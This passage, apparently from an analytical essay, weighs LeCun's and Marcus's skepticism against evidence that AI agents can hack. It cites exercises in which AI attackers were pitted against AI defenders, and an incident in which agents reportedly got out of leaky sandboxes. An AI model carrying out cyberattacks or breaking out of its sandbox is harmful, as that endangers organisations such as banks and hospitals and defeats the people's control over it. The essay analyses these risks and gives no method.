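It is still unclear whether an error-prone agent could survive for long on a network with competent, alert defenders. AI defenders completely stopped AI attackers in some of the exercises, but those defenders had unusual freedom to reconfigure machines. This uncertainty is the skeptic's best remaining argument that unreliability protects well-run organizations, though the argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes.

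The cases barely affect LeCun's and Marcus's broadest claims. Language models may be a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and trustworthy general agents may need world models of the kind both recommend. Success at hacking can't refute these claims, because hacking has unusually good checks. It does show that today's systems could do serious damage even if the claims are right. One can agree with what LeCun told the Seoul audience, that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and still worry a good deal about cyberattacks on banks and hospitals.

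LeCun's comments on the Hugging Face incident don't rely on the models being incompetent either. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's view that the agents did exactly what they were asked to do and that "leaky" sandboxes were at fault. LeCun calls such incidents totally preventable. They may be, but preventing them depends on people building good sandboxes, and LeCun also says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

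The skeptical argument is strongest in fields without automatic checkers. A model that drafts legal filings or plans a business strategy can't run its answer and watch for a crash, so the success of bug-hunting agents gives little reason to expect equal reliability there. But even in these fields, the argument supports only the conclusion that agents will often be wrong. How safe they are depends on what people let them do before anyone checks their answers.
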